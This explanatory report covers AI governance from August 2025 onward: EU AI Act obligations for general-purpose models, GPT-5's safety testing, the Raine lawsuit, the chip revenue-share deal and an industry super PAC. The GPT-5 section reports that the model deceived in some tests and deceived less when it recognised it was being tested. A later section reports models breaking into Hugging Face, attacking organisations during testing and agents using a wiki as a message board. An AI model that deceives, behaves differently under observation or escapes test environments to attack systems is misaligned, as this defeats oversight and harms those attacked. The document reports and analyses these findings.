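# AI governance in August 2025: EU rules for general-purpose AI, GPT-5, Raine v. OpenAI, the chip revenue deal, the AI super PAC and the UN panel

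## AI governance at the start of August 2025 and the EU's new rules for AI models

AI governance covers the laws, company policies and international agreements that shape how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. At the end of July 2025 the European Union had a general AI law, the AI Act, which was taking effect in stages. Bans on a few practices had applied since February, and rules for the models behind products such as ChatGPT came next. The United States had no general federal AI law. The federal government controlled exports of AI chips, and states passed narrower AI laws. On 1 July the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed freeze on those state laws. Developers wrote their own safety policies, and courts could apply ordinary liability law to chatbots, though they had little experience doing so. At the United Nations, governments had promised in September 2024 to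 set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, and were still negotiating the terms.

Six events followed in August 2025:

- **2 August:** the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models began to apply.
- **7 August:** OpenAI released GPT-5, which it had tested under its own safety policy.
- **11 August:** President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the US government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China, in return for export licences.
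- **25 August:** AI investors and executives launched a super PAC, a campaign committee that may spend without limit, with more than $100 million behind it.
- **26 August:** the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California.
- **26 August:** the UN General Assembly created the promised panel and dialogue.

### Which models the EU rules cover

The Act puts its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning a model that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the firm is based. Because "a wide range of tasks" is hard to measure, in July 2025 the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a threshold for training compute, the total number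 of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

The compute threshold is indicative. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model above it can fall outside the rules if it lacks generality, and one below it can still be covered. *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?*, an August 2025 briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, gives the example of a large model that meets the threshold but falls outside the rules because it only transcribes speech. The firm also notes that the Commission first considered a threshold ten times lower.

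A hundred times higher comes the second line. Above 10^25 FLOP the Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk, its label for the large-scale risks of the most capable models. A common rule of thumb shows where real models land:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The factor of six arises because processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how the parameters should change takes about four more.

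| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Position under the rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 17 trillion | 1.0 × 10^23 | at the line for general-purpose models |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | general-purpose, below the systemic-risk line |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | presumed systemic risk |

The amount of training data counts as much as model size toward the upper threshold, so the 70-billion-parameter model would also cross it if trained on about 24 trillion tokens.

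A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the upper threshold, or of learning that it will. It may argue in the same notification that its model does not match the most advanced models. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

A separate rule covers firms that modify someone else's model, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller dataset). Such a firm becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and its duties then apply only to what it changed. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a third is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train it on another five trillion tokens. Hardly anyone fine-tunes on that scale, which is why the Commission chose the threshold.

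One objection is that compute is a poor proxy for risk. In Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), lawyers reported seeing institutions quickly change what openly available models could do by fine-tuning them on fairly small datasets, with far less than a third of the original compute. The Act addresses this objection for whole models by letting the Commission designate a model as carrying systemic risk, whatever its compute, if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The Commission can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It must also adjust the threshold as the technology changes.

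That seems a reasonable backstop, but somebody has to notice the dangerous model first, and designation does not tell a small firm beforehand whether its own fine-tune makes it a provider. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### What providers must do

Article 53 of the Act sets the duties for every general-purpose model. The provider must:

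- keep technical documentation on the model's design, training, compute and energy use, and hand it to the AI Office on request (the AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models);
- give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting the opt-outs of rightsholders;
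- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay"; and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists systemic risks ranging from chemical, biological and nuclear incidents to hacking, manipulation and loss of control over the AI.

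Providers of open-source models are exempt from both kinds of documentation and from appointing an EU representative, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. To qualify, a provider must publish the model's parameters, must not make money from the model, and must let anyone use, change and redistribute it. Clifford Chance points out that a licence doesn't qualify if it requires companies above a certain number of monthly users to get separate permission. Meta's licences for its Llama models contained such a clause. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

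The Act gives little detail about how to do all this. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, gives more. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to systemic-risk models, and its drafters assumed that 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to persuade the Commission that its own way of complying is adequate, and it may face more requests for information.

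Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. Meta refused, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it had to show by other means that it met the duties on transparency and copyright. Both companies still had to comply with the Act, since the duties come from the Act and the Code is one way of meeting them.

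The duties applied from 2 August 2025 to models that came onto the market from then on. Models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. No public authority could punish a breach until 2 August 2026, when the Commission's power to enforce the duties, including with fines, would begin. For the year in between, the AI Office promised to assume good faith and work with signatories that did not carry out every commitment in the Code at once.

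### GPT-5 and the missing summary

OpenAI released GPT-5 five days into that year. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* requires a provider to publish its summary by the day the model reaches the EU market. The template is mandatory and covers the size of the training data by type, the large public datasets, the names of the provider's web crawlers, the use of customers' data and of AI-generated data, and the most relevant websites crawled (the top 10% of domain names by volume of content).

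OpenAI published no such summary of its training data with GPT-5. Euractiv's Maximilian Henning reported the apparent omission that same month, according to *OpenAI's EU AI Act Statement Skips Training Data*. The summary was still missing in December 2025. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece from the digital-policy group Open Future, found a single sentence on training data in GPT-5's system card, the document in which OpenAI reports a model's safety tests. The sentence mentions public internet data, data from partners, and material from users and human trainers. Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's new models also had only brief descriptions, though both companies had signed the Code. Open Future suspected that the companies were delaying, each waiting for another to publish first. It also guessed that full summaries would embarrass them by showing that they had all trained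 on much the same data: all the public data they could get.

Did OpenAI break the law? That depends on something outsiders cannot see. In the Commission's view a model's life begins with its "large pre-training run", the long first stage of training on a great mass of data that gives the model its general abilities. Whatever the same developer does afterwards, before or after release, belongs to the same model. Two cases follow:

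1. If OpenAI built GPT-5 on a new pre-training run, GPT-5 was a new model and its summary was due on 7 August 2025.
2. If OpenAI built it by further training of a model already on the EU market, GPT-5 arguably counts as a later version of that older model, and the summary is not due until August 2027.

The name and the scale of the launch suggest a new model, but neither matters under the guidelines, and one sentence about "diverse datasets" does not show which case applies. Clifford Chance thought in August 2025 that the guidelines strengthened arguments of the second kind without settling them. Earlier drafts were stricter and applied the one-third threshold to the original developer too, so enough further training would have produced a new model. In the final text, the threshold applies only to other firms, as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025)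 also stresses. Oddly, this means a small company that retrains a model heavily becomes a provider with new duties, while the original developer can do the same work and keep the old deadline.

OpenAI's first full summaries came just before enforcement began. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, for a model on the EU market since 11 December 2025. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July 2026, for a model on the market since 23 April 2026. In both, OpenAI states that the model is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one, so it cannot claim the 2027 deadline for either. By the template's timing, the GPT-5.2 summary was more than seven months late and the GPT-5.5 summary about three.

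The two documents are nearly identical. Both report more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. Both name one public dataset, Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, without saying which edition. The template asks for the most relevant domain names, but OpenAI lists only kinds of site, such as research repositories and government resources. The GPT-5.2 summary mentions GPT-5 only as one of the models that produced synthetic training data.

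Researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab have tried to count the public summaries published across the industry. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, dated 7 August 2026, reported typical grades of C for transparency and lower for usefulness. The researchers complained that they had found several documents only by accident. No provider had named the websites it crawled. The lab's latest count, on its *GPAI Training Transparency* page, is 80 summaries found and 46 missing. Small European developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative get the best grades. OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 get C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness.

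Both totals have roughly doubled since August, so the rise in published summaries does not mean the gap has closed. The "missing" list is the lab's preliminary judgement. One summary can cover several versions of a model, and the lab was unsure whether OpenAI, which had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, owed a separate one for GPT-5.6 Sol.

GPT-5 appears on neither list. The lab gives no reason, and GPT-5's age alone does not explain the omission, because the missing list includes Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, both released the same week as GPT-5 in August 2025. On the public record, OpenAI has never published a proper summary for GPT-5, and it remains unclear whether it had to publish one in 2025.

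### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information under Article 91 of the Act, and evaluate a model and require access to it under Article 92. Article 93 lets it order a provider to reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. As Cornelißen explains in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), such an order normally follows a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Fines run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage sets the maximum for any company with turnover above €500 million. A false or incomplete answer to a formal request can also bring a fine.

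A later EU law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems but did not change these powers. The AI Office may lack the staff to use them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the policy group Pour Demain that judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, and it has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. But much of the system relies on what providers declare about themselves. In November 2026, an open letter from Pour Demain and others asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for instance on compute and test results (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

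The first formal requests for information went out within the month. Accounts give different dates, mostly because they describe different events. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates the letters to 24 August. On 26 August Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) gives 1 September, the date of a Commission press briefing.

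GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* puts the total number of recipients at more than 30. Euractiv applies that figure only to the questions on copyright, which went to companies that had published no training-content summary or had ignored informal approaches. Virkkunen did not say how many developers of the most advanced models received the second set of questions, on safety and security. These questions covered how companies guard their models against theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. She said some providers got no letter because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

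By then, several incidents had tested the safety duties more severely. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about another episode, in which its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. A spokesman would not say when the report had arrived, although the duty is meant to make providers report quickly. On 11 September the same spokesman reminded providers that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases".

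In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

The Act may not fit these cases well, because it exempts research and the models had escaped from tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this difficulty in the same month, and lawyers pressed it in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). People familiar with the Commission's plans counter that a provider can also fail in its duty to assess risk during internal research. The Act's text gives this argument some support, because the duty covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use.

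Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

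## GPT-5's safety testing and the Raine lawsuit against OpenAI

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, no EU authority could yet enforce the AI Act's safety duties. In practice, OpenAI decided under its own policy whether and how to release the model.

GPT-5 is a system of several models. In ChatGPT, a fast model answers most questions, and a slower reasoning model works through hard ones step by step before it replies. A router chooses between them according to the type of conversation, its difficulty, the tools it needs and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) treats the fast model as the successor to GPT-4o and the reasoning model as the successor to o3, and most of its comparisons are between each model and its predecessor.

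### How OpenAI decided to release GPT-5

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to measured levels of dangerous capability. It tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. In biology, a model counts as High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI may release a High model only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision.

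The tests included versions of the reasoning model that OpenAI had trained not to refuse, because refusals can hide a model's capabilities. In biology, the model beat the median expert at troubleshooting virology experiments but fell short of the median expert at repairing published laboratory protocols. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, found it about as capable as o3, which OpenAI had not treated as High.

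OpenAI treated the new model as High, although it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold. It said its main reason was to be ready for later updates that might meet it. It judged the model to be below High in cybersecurity and self-improvement.

The biology decision activated several safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all help with biological weapons and to withhold detailed practical help on research that could be used for good or harm. A fast classifier checks all of the reasoning model's traffic for biology and passes anything it flags to a second model, which determines whether the user may see the answer. OpenAI can also ban users and, in extreme cases, may report them to the police.

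GPT-5 also handles doubtful requests in a new way. OpenAI used to train its models either to help fully or to refuse, which works badly when the same question can have an innocent or a harmful purpose. When someone asks how to open a locked filing cabinet, for example, such a model risks refusing an honest owner or giving a thief full instructions. With "safe-completions", OpenAI trains the model to give the most helpful answer that is still safe. It might explain how to order a replacement key or find a locksmith, but leave out how to pick the lock. In one blind comparison, 25 testers with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and policing tried to get help planning violent attacks. They rated GPT-5's reasoning model safer than o3 65% of the time, which OpenAI attributed partly to this training.

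### What the tests found

OpenAI also measured sycophancy and deception. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user even when doing so is untruthful or bad for the user. OpenAI defines deception as a model misrepresenting its own reasoning or actions. To provoke it, OpenAI gave models tasks they could not complete and checked whether their responses disclosed this.

| Test (lower is better) | Earlier model | GPT-5 |
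| --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy score, fast model | 0.145 (GPT-4o) | 0.052 |
| Deception on coding tasks | 47% (o3) | 17% |
| Deception when browsing tools fail | 61% (o3) | 11% |
| Deception about a missing image | 87% (o3) | 9% |
| Responses flagged for deception in typical conversations | 4.8% (o3) | 2.1% |

The largest improvements should be discounted somewhat, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on similar impossible tasks and rewarded it for low sycophancy. The results from ordinary use are a better guide. Flagged deception fell by a little more than half, and in early trials with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among subscribers.

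Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, found that GPT-5's reasoning model acted deceptively in about 4% of runs designed to tempt it, compared with 8% for o3. But the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested, and it deceived less often when it did, which suggests its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test.

METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, had three weeks to look for dangers from GPT-5 acting on its own. As part of this work, it estimated that the model could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a margin of error from 65 minutes to four and a half hours. This measure, called a "time horizon", was 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to sabotage AI development or mislead its developers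 in a significant way, or to copy itself and escape control.

Those conclusions relied partly on information that only OpenAI could supply, including its assurance that training had not pushed the model to hide its reasoning. METR also pointed out that its access came late. If it had found a serious danger, the best time to act would already have passed, because a model can do harm before its public release, either inside the company or after someone steals it.

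The arrangement is weak because OpenAI writes the policy, runs most of the tests, and decides what the results mean. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a stricter biology classification than o3, although their test scores were close. That was cautious, but the same discretion could produce a looser classification. Under the April 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

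OpenAI argues that it acted before it had proof and did not rely only on its own staff. More than 400 outside testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours on GPT-5. OpenAI keeps part of its report on the safeguards confidential because, it says, the details could help attackers. METR said OpenAI's disclosures had given it much more confidence than it had in earlier evaluations. This approach has advantages over a policy with no outside testing, but none of the outsiders could stop the release.

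The framework's three tracked areas also leave out emotional dependence on a chatbot, a harm that mattered a great deal that month. In the system card, OpenAI called such dependence important, apparently rare and hard to measure, and said it was still working on reliable tests. Microsoft's testers otherwise rated the reasoning model highly, but found that its responses to some users in mental distress could be better.

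On the day it launched GPT-5, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some describing the loss of a companion. OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days, but withdrew it again in February 2026.

### What the Raines claim

Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, four months before GPT-5's release, and his parents' lawsuit concerns GPT-4o. Matthew and Maria Raine sued three OpenAI companies, chief executive Sam Altman, and unnamed employees and investors. In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), they allege that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to treat it as his closest confidant. They say it validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him harmful information and drew him away from his family. They blame deliberate design choices, including sycophancy, human-like mannerisms and a memory that stored intimate details.

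Four of the parents' seven claims allege either a design defect, meaning that the product was unsafe as designed, or a failure to warn of risks that OpenAI knew or should have known about. The parents make each allegation under both strict product liability and negligence. Under strict liability, a maker must pay for harm that a defective product causes, however careful the maker was. For negligence, the parents must show that OpenAI took less care than a reasonable company would have.

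The fifth claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices and lets courts issue orders against them. The last two are a wrongful-death claim, which covers the parents' own loss, and a survival action, which lets them pursue claims that Adam could have brought had he lived.

Strict liability applies only to products, and courts have been reluctant to treat words and ideas as products, which is one reason the Raines challenge ChatGPT's design. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let similar claims against Character.AI, another chatbot company, go ahead to the extent that they concerned the app's design. Her ruling does not bind California courts.

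If ChatGPT is a product, California law allows two ways to prove a design defect. The parents can show that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or that its design caused the harm, in which case OpenAI must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The second way looks more promising for them, since people have no settled expectation of how safe a chatbot should be, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence about what a safer one would have cost.

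They must also prove that the defect or the missing warning was a substantial factor in Adam's death, though not necessarily the only one. This may be the hardest part to prove, because suicide rarely has a single cause and a jury would have to judge what a safer chatbot would have changed.

The parents allege that OpenAI cut short GPT-4o's safety testing and overrode advice to delay so that it could launch the model in May 2024, ahead of Google. They also allege that its systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, but nobody stepped in. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they argue that OpenAI could already stop dangerous conversations, because it used the same technology to block requests for copyrighted material. If they can prove this, OpenAI will struggle to argue that it did not know of the danger or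 had no practical way to respond.

### OpenAI's answer

On the day of the suit, OpenAI published a blog post, "Helping people when they need it most". The company acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones, as the effect of the safety training weakens. It also promised parental controls, which it introduced the following month.

OpenAI denied in court in November 2025 that it had caused Adam's death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using it. It also argued that he had misused ChatGPT, because its terms barred under-18s from using it without a parent's consent and barred all users from bypassing its safeguards.

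The argument about seeking help bears directly on causation and on whether OpenAI gave enough warning. The misuse argument seems weaker. In California, misuse is a complete defence to strict liability only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and a maker can easily foresee that teenagers will use a popular chatbot without asking their parents.

OpenAI's later tests show how much room for improvement remained after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) compares ChatGPT's default model of 15 August with an update of 3 October, which OpenAI developed with help from more than 170 mental-health experts. The percentages are the share of responses that complied with OpenAI's policies.

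| Type of conversation | 15 August | 3 October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Signs of delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| User expresses intent to self-harm | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| User asks for self-harm instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

Language models graded the responses under OpenAI's own policies. OpenAI had built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August scores don't show how often ChatGPT failed in everyday use, and they probably make the improvement look larger than it was. The gains on self-harm, the subject most relevant to the Raines, were much smaller than those on the other two subjects.

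On 14 August, Reuters revealed that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said it had removed the passages. On 25 August, 44 attorneys general warned AI companies that they would answer for knowingly harming children.

### The case since 2025

The Raines filed a *First Amended Complaint* in October 2025. They now alleged that OpenAI had twice loosened ChatGPT's rules for conversations about self-harm in the year before Adam died, and they accused the company of intentional misconduct.

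In November, Fortune (2025) reported seven more suits against OpenAI, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, grouped *Raine* with 11 other cases and paused all 12 until a judge took charge of them. OpenAI had supported the grouping and the Raines had opposed it. Grouping the cases spares the courts from deciding the same questions twelve times, but it made the Raines, the first family to sue OpenAI over a suicide, wait for the other cases.

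The litigation has moved slowly. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers in August 2026. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). There appears to have been no ruling on whether ChatGPT was defective, no trial date and no settlement in *Raine*.

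Some later suits raise the different question of what OpenAI owes to people whom a user harms. The estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman, alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed her and then himself. Soelberg's own estate sued separately in federal court over his suicide. In April 2026 a judge refused to pause that case for the state proceedings (Daily Journal, 2026), so a federal court may decide some of the same legal questions first.

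That month, families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven more suits. According to Michigan Public (2026), they allege that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's account for planning gun violence and failed to tell the authorities. In a separate suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn anyone, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reported. That defence may be harder to use in the Tumbler Ridge suits if OpenAI's own systems had flagged the account.

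State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and a federal judge sent its case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Eight more states sued on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that these states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. OpenAI responded that it has strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

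The states may have an easier task than the Raines, because a state generally does not have to prove that a product caused a particular death to show that the company misled the public about safety. The sums can also be very large. On 17 November, Oregon announced a $2.035 billion action accusing OpenAI of endangering children and lying to parents, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026).

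## The chip revenue deal and the AI industry's super PAC

The US government controls foreign sales of AI chips through export licences. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires companies to get a licence to export certain goods with both civilian and military uses. The aim is to keep these goods from strengthening another country's armed forces. The controls also cover foreign-made goods with more than a minimal share of American content, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles licence applications.

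### How the government came to ask for 15%

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to stay within US limits on sales to China. On 9 April 2025 the government told the company that it would need a licence to sell the H20 there. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025). AMD's comparable chip, the MI308, also needed a licence.

In July both companies announced that the US government would let them resume sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to a trade agreement with China on rare-earth magnets. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump on 6 August, and the Commerce Department began issuing H20 licences two days later, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue* (Lowenkron and Sasso, 2025). On 11 August Trump confirmed that the government would take 15%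 of the revenue. He had asked Huang for 20% before they settled on that figure.

The sum is simple:

payment = 0.15 × revenue from licensed sales to China

Sales of $1 billion would yield $150 million. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in late April, and on the same terms it would have owed $690 million. Because the charge applied to revenue, a company would owe it even on chips it sold at a loss.

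BIS issues the licences, but some of its staff, including lawyers, learned of the deal from the news, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025). The article also cites an official who said the licences did not mention the payment.

### The legal objection

Critics made an argument with three premises:

1. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Its Export Clause reads: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State."
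2. The Export Control Reform Act forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with an application for an export licence.
3. The 15% was either a tax on exports or a fee for a licence.

If all three hold, the government had no right to the money.

The courts have read the Export Clause broadly. The Supreme Court has struck down taxes on shipping documents for exports and on insurance for export cargoes. It allows "user fees", which pay for a service the government provides, but a charge set as a percentage of sales doesn't look much like one. In Fortune's *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025), Derek Scissors of the conservative American Enterprise Institute called the charge on chip sales "about as standard a tax as it comes" in all but name.

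The constitutional argument may not cover Nvidia's chips, though, because they are made in Taiwan and the clause protects goods exported "from any State". If H20s went straight from Taiwan to China, a court might find that they were not exported from any state. The ban on licence fees is the stronger objection because it also applies to licences for foreign-made chips, although no court appears to have interpreted the ban.

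The best defence of the deal, that Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay and so the government imposed neither a tax nor a fee, isn't very convincing. Trump said he wanted the payment in return for releasing Nvidia from the restrictions, and a company that cannot sell without a licence has little freedom to decline. Thea Kendler, who oversaw export licensing under President Biden, thought the legal authority was "murky" even if these were side deals outside the licensing process.

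The agreement matters more to who would sue. Nvidia and AMD had the clearest right to, but they could have lost their licences if they won. Peter Harrell, a former National Security Council official, expected other exporters to sue if such charges became routine. Two Nvidia shareholders went to court in Delaware in January 2026, after the administration had announced a successor to the deal. They asked to see company records but did not ask the court to cancel the arrangement.

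### The security objection

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, argued that the government could not treat the same chips as both a threat and a source of revenue. A payment to Washington does not reduce any help the H20 would give China's military, and if the chip would give none, the case for restricting it is weak. The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, also objected, warning against giving the government a reason to approve sales that improve China's AI. Harrell was similarly concerned that agencies might grant risky licences for the money.

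Trump defended the sales by saying that the H20 was "obsolete" and that China already had an equivalent under another name. Nvidia argued that American chips could become the world's standard if the company was free to compete, and that tight controls pushed other countries towards Chinese technology. These are serious arguments for granting the licences, but not for the government taking a share. Ray Wang, a chip analyst at the Futurum Group, told Fortune (2025) that the 15% looked like an add-on to a decision the administration had already made in its trade talks with China.

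### Did anyone pay?

Nvidia reported no H20 sales to China for the quarter that ended in late July. Fortune (2025) reported that on 27 August its finance chief, Colette Kress, said officials expected to receive 15% but had "not published a regulation codifying such requirement". Nvidia also warned investors that paying could expose it to lawsuits and help competitors that faced no such charge. According to TechRepublic's *Nvidia Awaits Rules on US Plan to Take 15% of China Sales*, the company's position was that it did not have to pay until it saw "a true regulatory document".

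Chinese officials alleged that some H20s contained backdoors, and Capital Brief noted that Beijing urged Chinese companies not to use the chip. A US licence therefore did not guarantee sales, and the 15% share depended on them. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in December 2025 that her company was ready to pay the share on its MI308 shipments. There appears to be no public record of a payment by either company.

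### From a 15% share to a 25% tariff

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the deal as a model, while analysts who spoke to Fortune in August expected it to be a one-off. Bessent was closer to the truth, since Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in exchange for 25% of the revenue.

This time the administration wrote rules. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips like the H200 and began considering them case by case, on condition that an independent laboratory in the United States first tested each shipment's chips against the permitted limits. A presidential proclamation put a 25% tariff on the same chips when they entered the country. Chips therefore travel from Taiwan to the United States for testing, incur the tariff on arrival, and then go to China. The proclamation exempts chips for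 American data centres, research, start-ups and most other domestic uses, so the tariff may apply almost entirely to chips bound for abroad.

The government could now cite a law that authorises tariffs, Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, whereas it had cited none for the 15%. But the law lets the president "adjust" imports that threaten national security, and the Congressional Research Service raised the possibility that the administration was instead bringing chips into the country in order to tax them. Defenders can answer that the tariff might apply to some chips for domestic use, and that Nvidia could avoid it by manufacturing in the United States. Even so, if the testing rule exists mainly so that the government can collect its 25%, the objections to the August deal also apply to the tariff.

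In February 2026 Nvidia said that the US had approved small quantities of H200s for Chinese customers, but that it had earned nothing from them yet and didn't know whether China would allow the chips in. A bill in Congress, H.R. 6875, would require congressional approval for licences for certain advanced chips. As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on either arrangement.

### Leading the Future

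The Senate's vote in July 2025 against a freeze on state AI laws left companies facing rules from many states. On 25 August, investors and executives responded by launching Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs may not give money to candidates or coordinate their spending with them, so they mostly buy advertising for or against candidates.

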